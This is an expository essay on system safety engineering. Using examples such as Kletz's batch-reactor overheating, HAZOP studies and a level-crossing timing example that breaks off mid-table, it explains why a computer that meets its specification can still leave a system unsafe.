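# The system-level viewpoint in safety engineering: why verifying a computer's output does not verify that a system is safe

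## Computers in hazardous systems and the vocabulary of safety

Safety engineers try to keep the things people build from killing or injuring anyone, or from damaging property and the environment. Practitioners of system safety, one school within the field, treat safety as a property of a whole system, including the machinery, the computers, the people who run them and the surroundings they work in. In their view, a single part is neither safe nor unsafe. Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, gives the example of a spacecraft valve. An engineer can test the valve and state how likely it is to behave as specified, but whether that behaviour is safe depends on what the rest of the spacecraft is doing at the time. The same is true of a computer that runs a reactor or an aircraft, but this is easier to forget because people usually check a computer by looking at its output.

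### The control loop

An embedded computer is one that forms part of a larger machine, such as the computer that runs a car's cruise control. The driver sets a speed, say 100 kilometres an hour. A sensor at the wheels measures the car's speed and sends it to the computer, which subtracts it from the set speed and uses the difference to calculate how far to open the throttle. A motor (the actuator) moves the throttle, the car speeds up or slows down, and the sensor takes a new reading. If the car slows to 96 on a hill, the computer calculates a shortfall of four and opens the throttle further, then eases off as the speed recovers.

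The controlled process, or plant, is what the computer controls, in this case a car moving along a road among other cars. The driver is the human operator, who watches the road and can brake at any moment. Engineers call the loop closed because the computer's output affects its next input through the physical world. A device that opened the throttle by a fixed amount for each set speed, without measuring the resulting speed, would be open-loop, and the car would slow down going uphill.

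The computer receives only a stream of numbers about the car. If the driven wheels spin on ice, the speed reading rises even though the car is not going any faster, and the computer closes the throttle in response. Delay can also cause errors, because a throttle command that was right for the bottom of a hill can be wrong by the time it takes effect at the top.

### Accident, hazard, risk and safety

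An accident, which military documents call a mishap, is an unplanned event or series of events that causes death, injury, illness, damage to property or harm to the environment. Rushby (1993) explains in *Critical System Properties* that the definition includes the word "unplanned" because weapons are meant to destroy things, so it must distinguish intended destruction from unintended destruction in storage or on the launch pad.

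A hazard is a system state that can lead to an accident if certain other conditions hold. Engineers work on hazards because accidents depend on too much that they cannot control. In Rushby's example of air traffic control, two aircraft collide only if they come too close and the pilots fail to notice or cannot get out of the way. The control system cannot affect the pilots' alertness or skill, but it can help keep aircraft apart. The hazard assigned to it is therefore two aircraft coming closer than a stated distance, such as two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. For cruise control, a comparable hazard is a car following another too closely for its speed.

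Risk combines how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. The likelihood depends on how often the hazard arises and how often the hazard then leads to an accident. Rushby calls the latter danger. Suppose a car gets too close to the one ahead once in every 1,000 hours of driving, and one in 500 of these episodes ends in a collision. Collisions then happen once in every 500,000 hours. The designer of a cruise control can do a fair amount to reduce how often the car gets too close, but very little about how often this ends in a collision, because that depends on other drivers and the state of the road.

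Safety itself is harder to define. *Software Safety* (Leveson, 1987), a teaching guide, uses the definition then usual in American military work, "freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness or damage". It adds that safety is relative, since nothing is safe under all conditions and engineers can only aim at acceptable risk. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) drops this qualification and defines safety as the absence of losses that the people with a stake in the system care about, leaving engineers to measure how near they get. Leveson objects to formulas such as "as low as reasonably practicable", common in British standards, because the owner who profits from a plant and the neighbour who may breathe its fumes will disagree about what is reasonable, and no engineering calculation can settle it. She adds that few people would call a bank account secure if it had only two break-ins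 a month. The two definitions differ little in practice, since neither assumes that a real machine can be completely safe, but the later one separates the meaning of safety from the question of how much harm to accept.

### Reliability is something else

Reliability is the probability that something performs its intended function for a given time under given conditions. A more reliable machine is often safer, but not always, as Leveson showed in 1986 using the example of munitions.

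A shell has to explode when it reaches its target and at no other time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a firing circuit fails to fire one time in 100 and fires by mistake, because of a knock or a stray current, one time in 10,000. Suppose also that circuits fail independently. A designer worried about duds fits two circuits, either of which can set off the charge. The shell is now much more reliable, with only one dud in 10,000, but the chance that it explodes by accident and kills its own crew has doubled to about one in 5,000. If the designer instead requires both circuits to fire, the chance of an accidental explosion falls to one in 100 million, but about one shell in 50 is a dud. Any designer who adds a second way to trigger something faces the same trade-off.

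A system can be safe yet unavailable, meaning not ready to do its job. A shell that never explodes is an extreme example. Rushby takes a more realistic one from Leveson's work on the protection system of a nuclear reactor. A program compares several measurements with their limits, marks any that lie outside as "tripped", and shuts the reactor down if certain combinations have tripped. The obvious way to write the program is to start with nothing tripped and check the measurements one by one. But if it stalls halfway through, a dangerous reading may never be marked, and the reactor keeps running. The safer program starts with everything tripped and clears each measurement only after finding it within its limit. If this version stalls, the reactor shuts down unnecessarily, and the plant loses output but nobody is hurt.

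This only works where stopping is safe. An aircraft in flight cannot safely stop, so for its flight controls, reliability and safety are much closer to being the same. That may be part of why people trained on aircraft and people trained on weapons or reactors have tended to misunderstand each other on the subject.

Verification means checking that a product meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do. Validation means checking that the product and its specification suit their intended purpose. If a cruise control's specification requires it to hold the set speed to within two kilometres an hour, verification means showing that it does. Validation includes judging whether a car should hold its speed on a wet bend or behind a slower lorry. Verifying safety is different from both, because it means showing that the system will not reach a hazard, whatever its specification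 requires.

### From aircraft to missiles

System safety grew out of American military programmes after the Second World War. According to Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003), the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and 8,547 people died in them. The Air Force blamed most of these accidents on pilots. Many engineers in the industry disagreed and argued that designers had to build safety into an aircraft, just as they built in performance and stability. The phrase "system safety" may date from a 1954 seminar paper by C. O. Miller, a pioneer of aviation safety.

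The intercontinental missiles of the 1950s carried no pilot. Porch (1962), in *Missile Safety*, wrote that a skilled pilot can make up for faulty equipment, land the aircraft, and hand it over for repair, whereas the malfunction of one small component may destroy a whole missile. A missile may also wait for years before launch, and then every part has to work the first time.

Nobody was responsible for the safety of the early Atlas and Titan missiles as a whole. Each designer and engineer was responsible for his own part, and problems at the interfaces between parts went unnoticed. Within 18 months of the fleet of 71 Atlas F missiles entering service, four had blown up in their silos during tests. Leveson quotes an Air Force handbook on a silo with an elevator that lifted the fuelled missile to the surface for firing. The designers had sized the elevator's counterweights for raising the missile,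 and had not considered that crews would have to lower it, still fuelled, after peacetime exercises. The first time a crew tried this, the drive held until the last five feet, then the missile fell, leaving a hole about 100 feet across where the 40-foot-wide silo had been.

Until then the Air Force had relied on what engineers called fly-fix-fly, which meant investigating each accident, correcting its cause, and adding the correction to the standards. This works well where designs change slowly, and Leveson credits it with much of the success of commercial aviation. It is poorly suited to nuclear missiles because it depends on investigating accidents after they happen. The Air Force therefore published a specification for system safety in 1962, and the Minuteman missile became the first weapon whose contract included a formal safety programme. The Defense Department required such programmes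 on all its development contracts from 1966 and issued a common standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969. The main activity in these programmes was hazard analysis, a systematic search for hazards and the ways a system could reach them, done early enough to change the design.

### Why software fitted badly

These programmes took many of their techniques from work with valves, relays and wiring, and from the neighbouring discipline of reliability engineering. As Leveson pointed out in the 1987 guide, hardware reliability techniques aim at random failures. Relays wear out, for example, and a manufacturer can run a thousand of them, count the failures, and expect a similar rate from the next thousand. Where one relay is not dependable enough, an engineer fits three and uses the majority output, on the assumption that they will not all fail together.

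Software does not wear out. Its faults are present when it is installed and stay hidden until some input triggers them. If three computers run the same program, that input will make them all fail at once. Separate teams can write different versions, but Rushby notes that several experiments contradicted the assumption that such versions fail independently. This was a particular concern for the nuclear industry, whose very low calculated accident rates relied on treating a reactor disturbance, a failure of the protection system and a breach of the physical barriers as independent events. That assumption was plausible while each depended on different physics. According to Leveson, replacing physical devices with software invalidated it, and this slowed the introduction of computers in nuclear plants.

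Programs are also harder to test than physical structures. A beam that holds ten tonnes and twenty tonnes will hold fifteen, because steel responds smoothly to load. A program moves between a huge number of separate states, so it can handle inputs of ten and twenty correctly and fail at fifteen if that value sends it down a different branch of its instructions. Testers can't try every combination of inputs either. Two 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, about 18 billion billion, which would take more than 580 years to test at a billion tests a second. The program's memory of earlier inputs can also change its response to the current ones, which adds still more cases to test.

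A pump designer can choose parts with decades of service behind them, but in 1987 Leveson judged extensive reuse of already certified software infeasible, so control programs were usually new. Programmers often wrote them for machinery that was also new or did not exist yet. They had to make assumptions about how the machinery would behave and test the programs against simulations whose accuracy nobody could guarantee. The difference is somewhat smaller now, since many control systems run on operating systems with long records of use. But a good record in one machine is weak evidence of how the same code will behave in another, where it receives different inputs.

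This matters more because reliable hardware does not always back up the software. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective on a radiation machine that massively overdosed six people in the 1980s, that software often replaces hardware interlocks and backups in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons. Where hardware backups remain, software often controls them.

### The 1986 survey

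Leveson, then a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, had been writing about software safety since a 1981 technical report. Her survey of the field, *Software Safety: Why, What, and How*, appeared as a technical report in February 1986 and in the June issue of *ACM Computing Surveys*. The research area was young, and much of the survey dealt with unsolved problems.

She argued that accidents in computer-controlled systems came largely from a gap between system engineers, who treated the computer as a black box, and software engineers, who treated it as a device that responds to stimuli. She concluded that engineers could verify safety only by relating the computer's inputs to the behaviour of the whole system, not just to the computer's output.

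## The computer as a black box and as a stimulus-response device

Both views Leveson criticised are simplifications that engineers commonly use. A black box is a part that an engineer describes by its inputs, its outputs and perhaps its failure rate, without looking inside. System engineers, who divide a machine's functions among its parts, treat most parts this way, since nobody could design an aircraft while thinking about the inside of every pump. When they treat the computer as a black box too, their drawings show which sensors feed it and which actuators it drives, and they leave the program's logic to others.

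This works for a pump because a pump goes wrong in only a few ways. It stops, leaks or delivers too little, and an engineer can work out how each would affect the plant. A computer can go wrong in many more ways, often without any part breaking. Leveson (1986), in *Building safe software*, sketches a fault tree, a diagram that traces a harmful event back to its possible causes, for a hospital system that monitors patients. One of the causes is "computer fails to raise alarm". An engineer who treats the computer as a black box has to stop there. The program may have crashed, checked each patient too rarely, or discarded a pulse of 220 as a faulty reading because its programmer thought such a pulse impossible. In the last case, a nurse who was shown the rule could have quickly spotted the mistake, but a failure rate would not include it because the program is working as designed.

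Software engineers see the same computer from the inside. A stimulus arrives, such as a message or a clock tick, the program processes it, and a response goes out. The program is correct if it produces the specified response to every stimulus, given whatever it has stored from earlier ones. This definition ignores the response's effect on the controlled process. Suppose the hospital's specification calls for an alarm whenever a patient's pulse passes 120, and the program sounds one every time. On a busy ward that might mean an alarm every few minutes, nearly all for patients in no danger, and after a week the nurses start to ignore them. Leveson's tree lists a nurse who does not respond as a separate cause. A software engineer could test the program thoroughly without learning that its correct alarms had made nurses less likely to respond.

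Someone who knew both the ward and the alarm threshold would probably see the problem. But if Leveson was right about the two professions, neither the people who knew the ward nor the people who set the threshold looked at both.

### The sources for the two views

For the black-box view, Leveson's survey cited a 1981 work by Griggs, a 1983 work by the chemical industry safety specialist Trevor Kletz, and a draft *Software Safety Handbook* from the US Air Force. For the stimulus-response view, she cited two designers of methods for writing software requirements, Alford in *SREM at the Age of Eight; The Distributed Computing Design System* (1985) and Davis in *The Design of a Family of Application-Oriented Requirements Languages* (1982).

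Five citations are thin support for a claim about how two professions think. The claim about software engineers is easier to check, because detailed descriptions of Alford's method survive. Davis worked at GTE Laboratories, the research arm of a telephone company. An earlier paper from there, *PLP* (Davis, Miller and colleagues, 1979), presented an automated tool for processing requirements. Telephone exchanges suit the stimulus-response view well. A caller lifts the handset and the exchange returns a dialling tone. An error here usually results in a lost call, but the view is riskier when the response moves something heavy or hot.

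### How SREM describes software

SREM, the Software Requirements Engineering Methodology, was developed for missile defence. In 1974 a US Army research centre began paying for work on how to develop the large, fast programs it would need, and the contractor TRW took on the work on requirements. TRW had reason to think requirements were a weak point. Bell and Thayer, in *Software Requirements*, analysed data on the requirements for two very different kinds of software and found that the problems were important and surprisingly similar.

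Alford, Browne and Burns (1977), in *Software Requirements Engineering Methodology*, teach the method through a small example, the Track Loop System. A radar reports what it detects to a computer, the computer sends orders back to the radar, and a command centre tells the computer what to track. The requirements engineer first lists the computer's interfaces and the messages that cross each one. The command centre can send four types of message: start an engagement, end it, begin tracking an object, or stop tracking one. A message to begin tracking carries an identifier for the object, an estimate of its state, and the uncertainty of that estimate.

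Next the engineer draws a requirements network, or R-net. Alford and colleagues describe an R-net as the flow of processing required "in response to a single stimulus", so the term "stimulus-response" is close to their own wording. The network for a message from the command centre begins with a check of the message's header. It then splits into four branches, one for each type of message, and a fifth for a message that matches none of them. The branch for a new object starts a track and sends a record to permanent storage, while a parallel branch sends an acknowledgement to the command centre. Each path must end at an output interface or at a mark showing that processing stops.

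The method had several advantages. Engineers had previously written such requirements in English or drawn them as block diagrams, and Alford and colleagues report that both left ambiguities and that paths through the diagrams were hard to trace. Even in their small example, drawing the networks could expose gaps in the source documents. The documents had headings for "Message Acknowledgement" and "Error Handling" with only a note under them that the content was still to come, and they provided no channel for sending anything back to the command centre. An engineer drawing the path has to decide whether an acknowledgement goes out and through which interface. Under SREM, the engineer was supposed to record the question and the assumption in a shared database, so that the next person would not quietly assume something else. Because the requirements were in a formal language, SREM's software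 tools could also check that the data connected up and build a simulation directly from the requirements.

SREM also treated the computer as having memory, so its response to a stimulus could depend on earlier messages. In one of its examples, a first network stores a value X whenever a suitable message arrives, and a second adds the stored X to a number Y from a different message. With invented figures, a Y of 3 produces 5 if the stored X is 2, but 10 if another message has just changed X to 7.

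Alford and colleagues also made clear that the requirements had to work in the world. They wrote that "no amount of static testing can fully validate a set of requirements", and they provided for simulating the required software against a model of its surroundings, including the incoming threat. This goes part of the way towards what Leveson asked for nine years later, and "stimulus-response" describes SREM's notation better than it describes the whole method.

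Her criticism applies more strongly to SREM's starting point. SREM began after system engineers had decided what the computer should do and which other parts of the system it should exchange data with. The requirements engineer then asked what data came in, what data had to go out, and what processing would turn one into the other. SREM had eight phases, from defining the interfaces to demonstrating that a program could meet the requirements, and none of them was a search for hazards. A simulation can show that the required software tracks its targets, but engineers can simulate a dangerous situation only after someone has thought of it.

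### A trial of the method

The US Air Force paid Martin Marietta to try SREM on two of its systems, and Stone, Hartschuh and Castor (1984) reported the results in *SREM Evaluation*. The larger system had a 515-page description in English. Translating this description into 35,550 lines of formal requirements took 20 months and 11,277 hours of engineering work, and exposed 82 errors in it. Of these, 35 were omissions or unused items, 30 were inconsistencies or misuses, and 17 were ambiguities or places that lacked detail. The engineers found about 76 of the errors by reading and thinking as they translated. The automated checks found the other six or so, all inconsistencies or misuses.

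The evaluators estimated that the work took roughly 120 hours per error and called this clearly worthwhile, since an error found in final testing had cost around $10,000 to correct on two earlier missile programmes. The saving is smaller than it sounds, because 120 hours of an engineer's time also cost thousands of dollars. Still, the result supports the idea that working through each path carefully exposes mistakes that ordinary reading misses.

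All three classes of error are faults in a document, and a careful reader can often find them without knowing much about the equipment. None of the classes covers a requirement that is clear, complete and consistent with the others but wrong for the machinery. The evaluators may have noticed some requirements like this, but their summary had no category for them.

The engineers in the trial also had difficulty where outputs affected later inputs. The smaller system worked by prompting its users and acting on their replies. SREM treats each reply as a new stimulus, so the engineers had to add markers to the requirements to link each reply to its prompt. Stone and colleagues say this made the requirements much less clear. They also found it very difficult to express real-time behaviour, and the language could not describe parallel processing in detail where the order of events mattered. A prompt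 that brings a reply is a simple feedback loop, with a person in place of the plant. The notation was therefore probably also awkward for a valve that changes a temperature, which in turn changes the next valve command, although the evaluators did not test such a case.

Alford and Lawson (1979), engineers at TRW, saw part of the problem. In *Software Requirements Engineering Methodology (Development)*, they noted that software problems often originate in earlier decisions about the whole system, so they extended their study back to the point when someone first sees a need for a weapon. The main problems they listed were complexity, communication, validation, traceability and responding to change, with no separate heading for hazards.

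### Two ideas that look similar

Despite its name, black-box testing has little to do with the black-box view. Software people usually do the testing. They choose inputs, run the program and compare its outputs with the specification, without reading the code. The program passes if each input produces the specified output, which is the stimulus-response standard of correctness. This is a sound way to find out whether a program meets its specification. A tester can also apply the method to a whole car on a test track, and then the result does depend on how the car moves. Whether a black-box test provides evidence about safety therefore depends on whether it tests the program alone or the whole system.

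The same is true of the four-variable model of Parnas and Madey, a well-known way of writing requirements. US Navy researchers used the model for the flight software of the A-7 aircraft as early as 1978, and engineers in Ontario used it in the 1990s to redesign the shutdown software of the Darlington nuclear plant. Patcas, Lawford and Maibaum (2013), in *From System Requirements to Software Requirements in the Four-Variable Model*, explain that at the top level the model treats the whole system as a black box. But the box contains the sensors and actuators as well as the computer, and its inputs and outputs are physical quantities.

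Let *m* stand for the physical quantities that the system monitors, such as the pressure in a reactor, and *c* for those it controls, such as the shutdown signal. The software receives the numbers *i* and sends out the numbers *o*. The sensors relate *m* to *i*, the software relates *i* to *o*, and the actuators relate *o* to *c*. The system requirement relates *m* directly to *c*, without *i* or *o*. A further relation describes physical limits, such as the fastest an aircraft can climb.

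Patcas and colleagues give the example of a converter that turns a voltage into a number with an accuracy of half a volt either way, so a true 2.5 volts may reach the software as 2, 2.5 or 3. Suppose the reactor must shut down at 3 volts and must keep running at 2.5 (these limits are invented). A reading of 3 could come from either voltage, and any response to it would be wrong for one of them, so no program can meet the requirement with this converter. Patcas and colleagues prove the point in general. Leaving aside the actuators, their result is that acceptable software exists only if, for every reading, some output is acceptable for all the physical states that could have produced that reading. A programmer told to "shut down when the reading is 3 or more" could write a program that passes every test of its outputs, but the reactor would still sometimes shut down when it should be running.

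This kind of black box is compatible with Leveson's position because it relates the computer's behavior to physical quantities. The requirement can still be wrong. If the experts choose the wrong pressure for a shutdown, the mathematics will reproduce their mistake in the software.

### Why the professions saw different things

Software engineering was a young discipline whose name came into general use only after a NATO conference in 1968. By the 1970s, the armed forces were already buying programs too large for anyone to understand completely. Alford and Lawson blamed the cost and difficulty of military software partly on software engineering's short history. Roger Weber, the Air Force's project engineer, wrote in a foreword to their study that the discipline had concentrated on building and testing programs, the more visible work, and had relatively neglected requirements. In 1986, Leveson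 said much the same about software engineering research.

Leveson also blamed "a certain cubbyhole attitude". Computer scientists concentrated on the computer, engineers concentrated on the physical and mechanical parts, and few people dealt with the interaction between the two. In her survey, she credited this diagnosis to the safety engineers Ericson, who had written on software and system safety in 1981, and Griggs. She reported that safety engineers who had studied mishaps involving computers concluded that poor design foresight and errors in specifications were the greatest cause of software safety problems, but she did not say how many mishaps they had studied. She also offered two other explanations, the neglect of requirements in research and the difficulty of working out what software should do.

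Training can keep the disciplines apart. A chemical engineer learns how heat and pressure behave, and a programmer learns how to turn a written problem into a correct program, so each can finish a degree without studying the other's subject. Even when they talk, they may use the same word for different things. A plant engineer calls a valve "closed" when it has taken eight seconds to shut and may still leak a little, while a programmer may mean that a stored value changed from 1 to 0 when the command went out. An unfamiliar word would be safer, because the programmer would ask what it meant, but "closed" is so familiar that neither has any reason to ask.

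The division of labour was still in place in 2013. Patcas and colleagues describe how experts on the process write the requirements for a control system and record what is physically possible, system designers specify the sensors and actuators, and software engineers must devise a program that fits all of this. They quote an earlier judgement that extracting the software's requirements from these documents is "often an exercise in frustration". They add that the documents often change early in a project, so the software engineers must repeat the work.

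That is evidence that the work remained divided, a weaker claim than Leveson's. Large projects have to divide their work, and the four-variable model at least gives each group a written statement of what the others have assumed. Neither Patcas and colleagues nor the earlier studies of SREM measured how often system engineers and software engineers misunderstood each other, or how many of those misunderstandings led to a hazard. The evidence for a damaging gap between the professions therefore comes mainly from accidents, where investigators can compare what each group knew with what the machine did.

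## A reactor accident caused by an instruction that was followed

Kletz described one such accident in the 1983 work that Leveson cited for the black-box view. He had told the story two years earlier in *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*, one of the newsletters he wrote for engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries. Kletz recalls in *Safety Newsletter Introduction* that the company made him a safety adviser in 1968, after ten years in which its fatal accident rate had worsened. He had spent most of the previous 16 years running production. The accident happened at another company, which he did not name.

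### What happened

The reactor processed one batch of chemicals at a time. Once the catalyst was in, the reaction gave off heat, which boiled some of the liquid. The vapour rose into a reflux condenser, where cooling water carried the heat away and turned the vapour back into liquid that drained into the reactor. A computer controlled the valves for the catalyst and the water, and it had to increase the water flow after adding the catalyst.

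The computer was also programmed to leave all controlled variables as they were and sound an alarm if anything on the plant went wrong. One day it received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low. By coincidence, the catalyst had just been added, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and kept the water at the low flow it had reached. The operators investigated and found that the oil level was normal, but by then the reactor had overheated. The relief valve, which opens before the pressure can burst the vessel, discharged the contents into the atmosphere. Kletz mentions no injuries.

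Something in the oil gauge or its wiring produced a false reading, so Leveson's statement in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that no component failed in this accident is slightly too strong. But the reactor would have overheated even if the gearbox really had been short of oil, because the computer would still have held the water at the same low flow. A better gauge would have prevented the accident that day but left the plant exposed to the next fault that came at the wrong moment.

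### A heat balance

Kletz gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that warming the reactor and its contents by one kelvin (the same step as one degree Celsius) takes 10,000 kJ. The reaction releases 2,000 kW. Cooling removes 200 kW at the low flow and up to 2,500 kW at full flow. A kilowatt is a kilojoule per second, so with the flow held the temperature rises at

(2,000 − 200) ÷ 10,000 = 0.18 K per second.

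If the relief valve opens when the reactor is 60 K too hot, the reactor takes 333 seconds, or about five and a half minutes, to reach that temperature. An operator could easily spend that long checking a gearbox.

If the computer had held the temperature steady and let the water flow change, the cooling would have had to remove 2,000 kW. That is 80 per cent of its capacity, so the plant had enough cooling water.

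The timing of the alarm also matters. Suppose the computer normally takes one minute to raise the cooling steadily from 200 to 2,500 kW. Cooling overtakes the reaction after 47 seconds, by which time the reactor has warmed by about 4 K. A fault signal after that does no harm, because the computer holds a large enough flow. A signal after 30 seconds freezes the cooling at 1,350 kW, and the relief valve opens about 14 minutes later. In an eight-hour batch, only about one in 600 randomly timed fault signals would fall within those 47 seconds. A plant could run for years under this rule, with many harmless alarms, before anyone had reason to doubt it.

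Real reactions can be harder to control than the one in this example. According to a bulletin from the European Union's Joint Research Centre, the heat from a reaction can grow exponentially with temperature, while the cooling capacity grows only linearly. If the heat release in the example doubled with every 20 K rise in temperature, it would exceed the full 2,500 kW of cooling about half a minute after the hold began. From then on, even fully opening the water valve would not lower the temperature, and the relief valve would open after a little over two minutes.

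### The check each profession would have made

A software engineer would test the fault rule by sending the program fault signals and comparing its outputs with the specification. Suppose a test reproduced the exact circumstances of the accident, with the catalyst just added, the water valve barely open and a low-oil signal. According to the specification, the program should sound an alarm and leave every valve where it was. The program does this and passes. More tests would not have helped, because each would have compared the program with the same rule.

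ICI had a fault of its own that a test like this could have caught. On one of its plants, a microprocessor was supposed to switch off all its output signals if the power failed for more than 20 seconds. Instead it opened all the valves and restarted all the pumps.

The process engineers' check was a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. ICI pioneered the method, and by 1990 the offshore and water industries were using it too (Lihou, 1990, *The Role of Hazops in Getting It Right First Time*). A team who know the plant work through its drawings one section at a time. They combine a guideword, such as "more", "less" or "no", with a parameter, such as flow or temperature, to identify a deviation from what the designers intended. For each deviation, they record possible causes, consequences, existing safeguards and any recommended changes. In a University of Michigan exercise (2021), students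 do this for a batch reactor, and one of the deviations is less or no flow of cooling water.

Part of a sheet for Kletz's reactor might have looked like this (the entries are invented):

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less cooling water | Supply pump stops | Reactor overheats, relief valve opens | Alarm on low water pressure | Fit a standby pump |
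| Less cooling water | Computer holds the valve after a fault elsewhere | Reactor overheats, relief valve opens | None, since the water pressure is normal | Keep the cooling under control during faults |

Any process engineer could fill in the row about the pump, but the row about the computer requires someone who knows the fault rule. Kletz reports that a team had done a study of this type on the plant, but its members did not understand what went on inside the computer.

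People would have found the hazard if they had asked what the computer would do with the cooling water when a fault signal arrived just after the catalyst was added. To think of that question, a person has to know that the reactor soon needs far more cooling at that point, and that a fault in something as remote as a gearbox freezes the water valve. The process engineers presumably knew about the cooling, and the programmers knew about the freeze. The programmers must also have known that the water flow rose after the catalyst was added, since their program did it, but they could not tell from the order of the two steps that a five-minute wait between them is dangerous. This account of who knew what is inference, because Kletz describes only what the study team failed to understand and leaves out the programmers.

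### Extending the study to the computer

Kletz recommended including the program in the HAZOP. For every deviation, including loss of power or signals, the team should ask exactly what the computer will do and what will follow. If the result would be hazardous, they should consider different instructions and independent back-up systems. He also wanted designers to learn how operators react to computers. In another incident he described, a computer printed a long list of alarms after a power failure. The designers had assumed that the operator would shut the plant down at once, but he stood watching the printout and wondering what to do.

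Other engineers developed this kind of study under the name Chazop, short for computer HAZOP. Several versions existed by the mid-1990s, and *Computer Control and Human Error* (Kletz, 1995) surveyed them and presented a new one based on past incidents. Starting from incidents makes sense because the usual guidewords suit pipes better than programs. A team considering "less flow" would foresee the reactor accident only if someone also asked what could make the computer keep the flow low. A false gearbox signal does not fit any of the usual combinations of guideword and parameter.

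A study team can also identify a deviation and dismiss it. Kletz gave an example in a March 1978 ICI newsletter, which IChemE, the British institution of chemical engineers, has republished. An operator forgot to open a vent valve, and oil pumped into a vessel compressed the air inside until the mixture exploded, much as fuel ignites in a diesel engine. Kletz thought that a HAZOP team would have foreseen the closed valve. But the team might have decided that the worst result would be a relief valve lifting, and not investigated further.

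### Ambiguous sentence, wrong requirement or missing analysis

The fault rule can be read in two ways. To a control engineer, a "controlled variable" is usually the quantity that a control loop keeps at its target, such as the reactor's temperature. The water flow is the "manipulated" variable, which the loop changes to keep the temperature there. On this reading, the rule required the computer to hold the temperature, which would have prevented the accident. *Modeling System Safety Requirements Using Input/Output Constraint Meta-Automata* (2009), a companion to a paper on this reactor by Chen and Motet, uses the accident to show that ambiguous safety requirements can lead to reliable but unsafe systems.

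Some control systems are designed around this distinction. In the simulated reactor of *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), an AI agent responds to faults by choosing targets for temperature, level and inlet flow, while ordinary control loops move the valves. If the agent left all its targets unchanged, the control loops could still increase the cooling.

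The evidence that ambiguous wording caused the accident is weak. The surviving wording is Kletz's summary, not the plant's specification, and he never suggested that anyone had misread the instruction. Clearer wording might not have prevented the accident anyway, since the result might have been a clear order to freeze the valves. Holding the temperature is not always safe either. If the fault is a temperature sensor that reads too low, a computer relying on it will cut the cooling when the reactor needs more.

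Kletz objected to the rule as a blanket instruction and wanted designers to consider every fault separately, in every operating mode. Margetts (1987) made a similar point about batch processes, where the right emergency shutdown depends on the state of the process. Freezing everything is reasonable on a plant that runs steadily, because the plant will probably stay much as it was while someone investigates. A batch reactor, however, keeps changing even when the valves stay still. Correcting the requirement would have meant writing separate responses. With 40 fault signals and six stages in a batch (again invented figures), designers would have had 240 cases to consider, so the preference for a single rule is understandable.

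A response written for a particular fault can also do damage elsewhere. *OperAItor* (2026) tested AI agents on faults in a simulated chemical process. In two runs with a slowly failing hydrogen pressure valve, the original fault had already gone, but the process shut down after about four hours because the drum that collects liquid from the condenser had run low.

Later attempts to state the missing requirement show how hard it is to get right. *Formalizing Safety Requirements Using Controlling Automata* (Chen and Motet, 2009) models the program as states linked by actions. Normally the program opens the catalyst, then the water, and repeats. A low-oil signal can arrive in any state and triggers an alarm and a stop, so the model allows the program to open the catalyst and then stop without opening the water. The paper adds the constraint that opening the water must follow opening the catalyst.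 Combining this constraint with the model removes the dangerous sequence, and the program then responds to a low-oil signal only after it has opened the water. According to Control Global's *Lessons from Texas City*, a report on a talk by Leveson, her version was that water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst is added.

The plant may have met the literal wording of both conditions on the day of the accident. The computer had already started to increase the water flow, and some water was flowing. In the invented example, the water was removing 200 kW of heat while the reaction was releasing 2,000 kW. An adequate requirement must specify how much cooling the reactor needs and how soon, and nobody can write one without working out the heat balance.

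That favours Kletz's own diagnosis, that the analysis was at fault. A HAZOP team that had traced the computer's response through each stage of a batch could have found the wrong requirement and would have had to settle what "controlled variables" meant. The diagnosis benefits from hindsight, since the combination that caused the accident is much easier to pick out from 240 afterwards. Acting on it would also change more than acting on the other two, because someone who knows the program would have to sit in on the study, on every plant, before the design is final.

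Independent back-up would have depended less on anyone's foresight. Jones, in *Computers in Chemical Plant*, summarised an unstated number of reports of accidents and incidents with computerised control that had reached Britain's Health and Safety Executive by about 1990. He attributed more than 30 per cent to poor safety integrity, such as missing back-up and safety devices, and more than 10 per cent to poor specifications, often because nobody had recognised a hazard. On Kletz's reactor, a separate device could have turned the water fully on whenever the temperature rose too far, regardless of what the computer was doing or why. But someone would still have had to choose the temperature at which it acted. With a constant heat release, a device set to act at 10 K above normal would have saved the batch. If the heat release doubled every 20 K, that setting would have been too late, and the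 designer would have had to choose about 6 K.

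## Why correct output does not establish safety

Leveson held that checking a computer's outputs against its specification, however thoroughly, cannot establish that a system is safe. The computer in Kletz's reactor, for example, followed its instructions, and the reactor still overheated. That accident could be blamed on one badly written rule, but Leveson's claim was broader. It is a logical claim, so accidents can show that it matters but cannot prove it.

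The argument has five steps:

1. Harm happens in the controlled process and to the people near it. A computer's output is an electrical signal, which usually hurts nobody until it moves something.
2. A hazard is a state of the whole system, such as a train on a level crossing while the gate is up.
3. A specification covers only what the computer must do at its own inputs and outputs.
4. The effect of an output depends on the devices that carry it out, on what the process is doing at the time, and on how people react.
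5. Correct output therefore rules out a hazard only if certain assumptions about the process, the devices and the people are true.

The second and third steps follow from how engineers define the terms. Many documents titled "software specification" also describe the machinery, but a test of the program cannot check those parts. The fourth step is a fact about the world that matters more in some systems than in others. When a computer only controls an indicator lamp, little can go wrong outside the computer except a failure of the wire or the bulb. The conclusion is modest because in a simple system the extra assumptions may be few and easy to satisfy.

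### A level crossing

According to Heitmeyer, Labaw and Jeffords, in *A Benchmark for Comparing Different Approaches for Specifying and Verifying Real-Time Systems*, Leveson developed a railway crossing example to illustrate her software safety techniques, and it appeared in a 1985 paper she wrote with Stolzy. The crossing below is simpler, and its figures are invented.

A sensor 1,500 metres up the line detects an approaching train and signals the computer. The specification requires the computer to wait 30 seconds after the signal, to avoid closing the road too early, and then order the gate down. The program does this every time. The gate then takes 10 seconds to fall.

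| Event | Train at 30 m/s (108 km/h) | Train at 45 m/s (162 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor signals the computer | 0 s | 0 s |
| Computer orders the gate down | 30 s | 30 s |
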